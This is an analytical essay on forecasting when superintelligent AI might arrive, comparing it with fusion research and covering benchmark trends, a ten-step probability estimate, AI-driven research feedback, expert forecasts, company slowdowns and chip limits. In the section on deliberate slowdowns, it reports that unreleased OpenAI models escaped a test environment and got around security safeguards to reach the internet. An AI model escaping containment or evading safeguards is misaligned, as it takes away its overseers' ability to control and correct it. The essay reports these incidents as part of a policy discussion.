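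Short trials let AI researchers learn from many failures in the time it takes to build one tokamak, and researchers can test an idea on a small model first. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, notes that the relationship between a model's size and its performance has been fairly regular. Early fusion researchers lacked a similarly reliable guide, because plasmas behaved differently in real machines than in calculations.

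The spending on AI is harder to interpret. Capital spending pays for buildings and equipment, and much of the equipment serves existing customers or has nothing to do with AI. Even if only a tenth of the spending supported research, that would be several times what the world spends on fusion. But increasing the technology companies' spending tenfold would take several trillion dollars a year, whereas fusion spending could grow tenfold without most people noticing. If progress in AI depends on each budget being much larger than the last, it will have to slow down unless researchers find cheaper methods.

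### Measuring progress towards an unclear goal

The other two points favour fusion and quantum computing. Fermi's team could see how far the reproduction factor was below 1. AI researchers have many tests, but no known score on any of them marks the arrival of superintelligence. Sarma and colleagues report that leading tests often become useless within about two years, because the best systems get nearly everything right. Researchers then have to switch to a new test, so they cannot plot decades of progress on a single scale, as Wurzel and Hsu could for fusion.

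Measuring AI's abilities may get harder as they improve. People can check a mathematical proof they could not have found themselves, and see who won a game of chess. But they would struggle to tell whether a machine's economic policy was better than the best economist's without waiting years for the results.

There is no measure of progress toward superintelligence, so it could be closer or further away than it looks. At NIF, ignition was hard to predict from the years of slow gains before it. An AI system that could improve its own design might also advance suddenly, but nobody knows whether there is a threshold at which this would happen, or where it would be.

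Definitions of the goal also vary widely. Sarma and colleagues describe a survey in which AI researchers' median date for the full automation of labour was 69 years later than their median date for machines that outperform humans at every task, although the two goals sound similar. Superintelligence is vaguer still, since its definition depends on what counts as greatly exceeding the best humans.

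Engineers can reach a vaguely defined goal, but claims that they have succeeded or failed are hard to check. Helion's critics could see that "electricity from fusion" was an easier goal than "net electricity". Superintelligence is a vaguer goal, so an AI company could claim to have reached it by choosing a definition its system already met, and a sceptic could always dispute the claim by naming some task at which people were still better.

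### When useful products are good enough

The sales that help AI companies could also lead them away from superintelligence. Airliners today fly no faster than those of the 1960s. Most passengers preferred cheaper tickets to shorter flights, so manufacturers improved fuel use and reliability instead of speed. A business that uses AI to answer letters or write routine software may likewise prefer a cheaper version of a model that already does the job well.

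Demand for greater intelligence is probably stronger than demand for speed was. A slightly better scientist or military planner can be worth far more than a slightly faster flight, and AI companies want systems that can take over their own research. Competition between countries is another reason to continue. But these buyers may not spend enough to pay for ever larger models. If ordinary customers stopped paying extra for each improvement, AI companies would have to persuade investors to fund superintelligence for years before it earned anything, as fusion companies do now.

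## Forecasting when superintelligent AI arrives

Early forecasters of human-level AI were often far too optimistic, but more recent experts have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would improve.

### Mistakes in both directions

In *The New Science of Management Decision* (1960), Herbert Simon wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years" of doing any work a man can do. He still expected people to keep many jobs, because machines would be less economical at them. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, expected researchers to largely solve the problem of creating AI within a generation. But in 1980 computers still couldn't hold an ordinary conversation. By then the British government had cut most of its funding for AI research, after a critical 1973 report by the mathematician James Lighthill.

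The more recent errors were often underestimates of progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting contests, whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The experts put the chance at about 9% and the superforecasters at about 2%. Systems from two companies reached that standard in July 2025. In 2026 the institute reported that the median expert on its newer panel still seemed to be substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability.

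Some recent forecasts were still too optimistic. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because within five years software would read scans better than they could. Hospitals still need radiologists, whose work involves much more than reading scans. Machines seem to have passed difficult tests sooner than forecasters expected, but to be taking longer to take over whole jobs. High test scores are therefore weaker evidence about AGI than they look, because an AGI would have to be able to do whole jobs.

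Sarma and colleagues point out that few AGI forecasts have been resolved, so nobody can tell which forecasters deserve trust. A weather forecaster learns from hundreds of wrong predictions, but someone who predicts AGI in 2040 has to wait until AGI arrives or 2040 passes to find out whether they were right.

### Ten steps and a chance below 1%

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), Ari Allyn-Feuer of the drug company GSK and Ted Sanders of OpenAI listed ten things that would have to happen and multiplied their probabilities. They defined "transformative AGI" as AI that could do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less and was already in use on a large scale. They entered the paper in a contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 between about 10% and 45%.

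| Step, assuming that the earlier ones happen | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
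| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| Wars do not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

The three steps on running costs, robots and production are the main reason the final estimate is so low, because their joint probability is only 4.4%. All the possible derailments together reduce the estimate by less than a factor of three.

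Small errors in the same direction compound quickly when a forecaster multiplies so many probabilities. If each step were half as likely to fail, so that 60% became 80% and 16% became 58%, the answer would rise from 0.4% to 12%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that any method that multiplies ten probabilities is almost certain to give a low result. They believe they avoided two possible errors, which are overlooking alternative paths and failing to assume, when estimating each step, that the earlier steps have happened.

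Their figure for running costs may still contain the second error. They compared future computers with the human brain, which they estimated to perform 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second, and allowed for AGI needing up to 10,000 times more computation than the brain or 10,000 times less. But this step assumes that researchers have already invented AGI and a fast way to train it. Researchers could hardly do that without running many versions, so any AGI invented by 2043 is likely to be a kind that needs relatively little computation.

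Some of the inputs can now be checked against events since 2023. A language model that uses 100 billion parameters for each word and writes 100 words a second performs about 2 × 10¹³ operations per second, five million times fewer than the lower estimate for the brain. Companies rarely publish the sizes of their best models, but even one a hundred times larger would be far below that estimate. Language models can write software, so at least some skilled work needs much less computation than the comparison with the brain suggested, though this doesn't show that all work does.

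Chip production has also grown quickly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the total supply of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year. No war has cut off that supply, but only about four of the twenty years have passed. If the risk is the same every year, the chance of avoiding such a war until 2043 has risen only from 70% to 75%. We have learned less from events about cheap robots.

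The estimate is also of little use for forecasting superintelligence, because a machine that outthought every scientist would not count as transformative AGI if it cost $10,000 an hour and had no robots. Without the three steps on running costs, robots and production, the probabilities of the other seven multiply to 9%. That is only a rough guide to the chance of an expensive AGI, because such an AGI would still need some chips and governments might react to it differently.

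### How fast AI is improving

The base rate does not account for how good AI systems have become. METR, an American research organisation, measures this by timing skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and giving the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

| Model | Date | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
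| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first two values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). METR corrected its method in March, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it can no longer tell how good the best models are.

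In the January data, the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019 and every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates from the UK AI Security Institute and others put the recent doubling time at about four months. Going from a horizon of 16 hours to a working year, or about 2,000 hours, takes seven doublings. Models would reach a working year in the middle of 2028 if the horizon doubled every four months, and around the end of 2029 if it doubled every 196 days.

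Neither date is a forecast of AGI. A 50% success rate is too low for most jobs, and METR's tasks have clearer goals than much real work. Both dates also depend on the trend continuing well beyond the range in which anyone can measure it.

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. New tests can extend the scale, which partly solves the problem of tests becoming too easy. The best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Since 2024 the best score has risen by about 15 points a year, faster than before.

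### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Progress could become much faster if AI systems take over the work of improving AI. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports that Claude writes about 80% of the company's code. *RSI Is the New AGI* notes that the share was below 5% before the company released a preview of its coding tool. Anthropic also says that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, but the company used its own models to judge this.

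OpenAI's researchers are also spending much more on coding agents, AI programs that write and edit code by themselves. The median researcher's daily spending rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August, according to an OpenAI chart that Willison (2026) reproduces.

These figures measure how much researchers use AI, but not how much faster they make discoveries. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, yet Epoch's index kept rising at about the same rate. No published measurement shows that AI has doubled the overall speed of AI research for a sustained period.

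METR tested this on a smaller scale with a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that people had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and that METR estimated that each 1% gain took 16 hours of human work. At that rate, the whole speedup would have taken about 5,600 hours. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve a recent record, but they made only small contributions. The test was hard because people had already found the easier improvements.

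Cunningham and colleagues calculate when the feedback would sustain itself, so that progress accelerated even if companies added no researchers or computers. They find that each additional point on Epoch's index would have to make AI research about 15% more productive. A simplified version of their model shows where this number comes from:

1. A model gains one point on the index and makes research 15% more productive.
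2. The extra research makes algorithms about 15% more efficient, so they need correspondingly less computation to reach a given ability.
3. Each 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index, so a 15% gain adds about one point.
4. That point makes research another 15% more productive, and the cycle repeats.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the current gain in productivity at about 9%. In this version, each point of improvement then leads to about 0.6 of another, which leads to 0.36, and so on, for a total approaching 2.5 points. Feedback therefore multiplies the effect of each outside improvement by about 2.5, but it fades without new ones. The uranium pile at Columbia behaved the same way when its reproduction factor was below 1.

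The 9% estimate is very uncertain because it relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers. If AI made them four times as productive while the index rose by 15 points, the gain would be nearly 10% per point, but if it only doubled their productivity, the gain would be less than 5%. Surveys and company reports contain both productivity figures. Cunningham and colleagues also find that the gain has been increasing, so the feedback could become self-sustaining soon.

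Such a change might be hard to notice. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) finds that feedback can start amplifying itself before anyone sees progress accelerate, and that progress can be rapid without self-amplifying feedback. In a METR note (2026) on the *Economics* paper, two researchers who co-wrote the paper list several things that could make an acceleration die down, such as shortages of data or computing power. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

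### Combining the base rate with the evidence

Davidson's formula gives a starting point. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and 70 years of failure since 1956, the chance of AGI in the next ten years is

10/(299 + 70 + 10) = 10/379,

or 2.6%. The odds are 10 to 369. To include the recent progress, a forecaster has to judge how much likelier it would be if AGI were less than ten years away than if it were further off, and multiply the odds by that factor. A factor of 20 makes them 200 to 369, which is a probability of 200/569, or 35%.

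| First-trial probability | Base rate alone | Factor of 5 | Factor of 20 | Factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 5.6% | 23% | 54% | 86% |
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 12% | 35% | 73% |
| 1/1000 | 0.9% | 4.5% | 16% | 48% |

People who accept the same base rate can still disagree widely about the chance of AGI in the next ten years. Suppose two forecasters agree that if AGI were coming by 2036, there would be an even chance of seeing systems like today's by now. One thinks the chance would be only 1 in 200 if AGI were further away, because machines that do days of skilled work must be close to doing everything. She therefore multiplies the base-rate odds by 100. The other puts that chance at 1 in 10, because impressive machines have often turned out to lack something essential, so he multiplies the odds by 5.

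History gives some support to the sceptic. Programs that proved theorems and played draughts impressed people in the 1950s, but AGI did not follow within ten years. However, those programs did narrow tasks, while today's models do many kinds of paid work. A factor of 5 seems low for such a large change, but a factor of 100 requires confidence that no major obstacle remains.

Counting the same progress several times would also be a mistake. A forecaster might assign a factor of 5 to METR's time horizons, another 5 to Epoch's index and 4 to the amount of code that AI writes, and multiply them to get 100. All three rise when models get better at software, so together they may justify a factor only slightly above 5.

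### Current forecasts and what they predict

Forecasts use different definitions of AGI, so their dates aren't directly comparable. AI Impacts surveyed thousands of AI researchers in 2023 and asked when machines would outperform humans at every task. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel defined AGI as AI that beats a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Metaculus, a forecasting website, has one question about a system that passes a few specific tests and a harder one that also requires robotics. *My AI Opinions*, by the Astral Codex Ten blogger Scott Alexander, predicts when AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs.

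| Forecast | What has to arrive | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines better than humans at every task | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
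| Astral Codex Ten | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's dates are conditional on AGI arriving this century, to which the panel gave a median probability of 80%. An expert who held both median views would give AGI a 40% chance (0.8 × 0.5) of arriving by 2050. AI Impacts told its respondents to assume that scientific activity would continue without major disruption. Someone who expects a war or a long ban on AI research would therefore expect a later date than the survey's.

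The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes detailed scenarios of AI development, estimated in April 2026 that time horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. Alexander mostly defers to the group's forecasts, but prefers the dates of one member, Eli Lifland, to the earlier ones of another, Daniel Kokotajlo. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind are less precise. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, they call it plausible that powerful AI systems will exist by 2030.

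Forecasters have generally moved their dates earlier. The AI Impacts median for machines better than humans at every task was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. Sarma and colleagues think the shift is more convincing because surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power all show it. But these methods aren't fully independent, since the people who answer surveys and bet in markets read about the same new models. Sarma and colleagues also report that changing the wording of a question can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same. People with similar training and the same data still disagree widely.

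### From AGI to superintelligence

Most of these forecasts only cover AGI, but superintelligence could follow within months or take decades longer. Alexander gives separate estimates for two further stages. In the first, AI is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. In the second, an AI with its own laboratories and factories could make a century of technological progress in one year.

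| Wait after AGI | 25% chance | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI smarter than top geniuses | under 1 year | under 4 years | under 10 years |
| A century of progress in a year | under 2 years | under 10 years | under 50 years |

His median date for AGI is 2034, and his median wait from then until AI smarter than the top geniuses is 4 years. If the wait doesn't depend on when AGI arrives, his estimates for the two stages imply a median date in the early 2040s for AI smarter than the top geniuses. That is later than the 2038 you get by adding the two medians, because a long delay at either stage can push the date back by decades, while a quick result can bring it forward by only a few years. The two stages might well be connected, though, because a shortage of computing power could delay both.

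Alexander expects a short wait because in many fields AI has gone from worse than a child to expert level within a few years, and he considers the step from expert to genius smaller. In chess and Go, machines took only a few years to go from beating professionals to beating everyone. But in fields that are harder to practise than games, programs learn largely from human work, and geniuses have produced much less of it than experts have.

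He also expects it to take about ten years after AGI for AI to do half of knowledge-work jobs. On his median estimates, AI smarter than the top geniuses would exist before ordinary AGI came into wide use. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders required wide use, which helps explain how they could give such a low figure for 2043 and still expect "stunning advancements".

### Slowing down on purpose

Forecasts based on past progress assume companies will keep working at a similar pace. In August 2026, OpenAI paused its most advanced training after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, OpenAI paused training again in September after a model got around security safeguards and reached the internet. OpenAI said pausing put it at a competitive disadvantage.

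On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also announced a delay, in a statement quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires most of its abilities. The company wanted better protection against theft and more time to make the model behave as intended. Smaller research projects continued, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

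Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objects that outsiders can't verify either the original date or the new one. It accepts that Anthropic probably delayed something, because the company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

A six-week delay makes little difference to a forecast. At the recent rate, METR's time horizon grows by about a quarter in six weeks. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Its researchers can still use older models during that time, so the wait should delay progress by less than 14 days.

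In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants laws to slow AI development but calls a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He wants Congress to extend the waiting period to 60 to 90 days for every company, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Lifland replied the next day in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that making superintelligent AI safe would take many years of slower development. Because the American lead over China is much shorter, he wants an immediate pause followed by an international agreement.

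Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI can surpass human intelligence, with new safeguards before each step up. If governments enforced strict limits, superintelligence could take much longer to arrive even if AGI came on schedule.

The American government has resisted slowing AI development. In September, President Trump told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) described Congress as divided and thought major safety laws were unlikely before a serious incident. The Business Times reports that Democratic victories in the November elections have since made such laws more likely.

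Under a voluntary agreement with the administration, the largest companies promised in December to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and adopt minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These measures are meant to make AI safer, and they do not limit how fast it is developed.

A worldwide pause therefore looks unlikely for now. Alexander thinks that even if the United States decided to seek one, talks with China would have only a 15% chance of producing a well-designed pause that satisfied both countries and most AI safety researchers. Forecasters should still include the possibility of a pause in their estimates. Someone who thinks AGI has a 35% chance of arriving by 2036 if work continues, and that there is a 20% chance of a ban that would prevent AGI until then, should forecast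 0.8 × 35%, or 28%.

### Limits on chips, power and money

Companies may also slow down because they can't get enough computing power. If the supply of AI chips kept growing 3.3-fold a year, it would be about 150,000 times larger in ten years. If companies now spend $500 billion a year on this growth and the price of computation halves every two years, their annual spending would have to exceed the output of the whole world economy in less than seven years. The growth will therefore have to slow, and Cunningham and colleagues name electricity and capital among the likely constraints. Alexander expects a worldwide shortage of computing power around 2028.

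More efficient algorithms could partly make up for a shortage of chips. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that Epoch's index rises by about 15 points whenever the computing power available for training, adjusted for better algorithms, grows tenfold. They cite an estimate that algorithms become 3.5 times as efficient each year. If the computing power used for training grows as fast as the supply of chips, or 3.3-fold a year, the adjusted total grows about 11.6-fold a year (3.3 × 3.5). The index should then rise by about 16 points a year, close to the rate Epoch has measured.

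If the supply of chips stopped growing but algorithms kept improving at the same rate, the index would rise by only about 8 points a year. Progress might slow even more, because researchers need computers to find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and other work outside the final training runs. A forecaster who extends the trend of the last two years into the 2030s therefore assumes either that the supply of chips will keep growing at nearly its current rate or that AI will find better algorithms much faster than people have.
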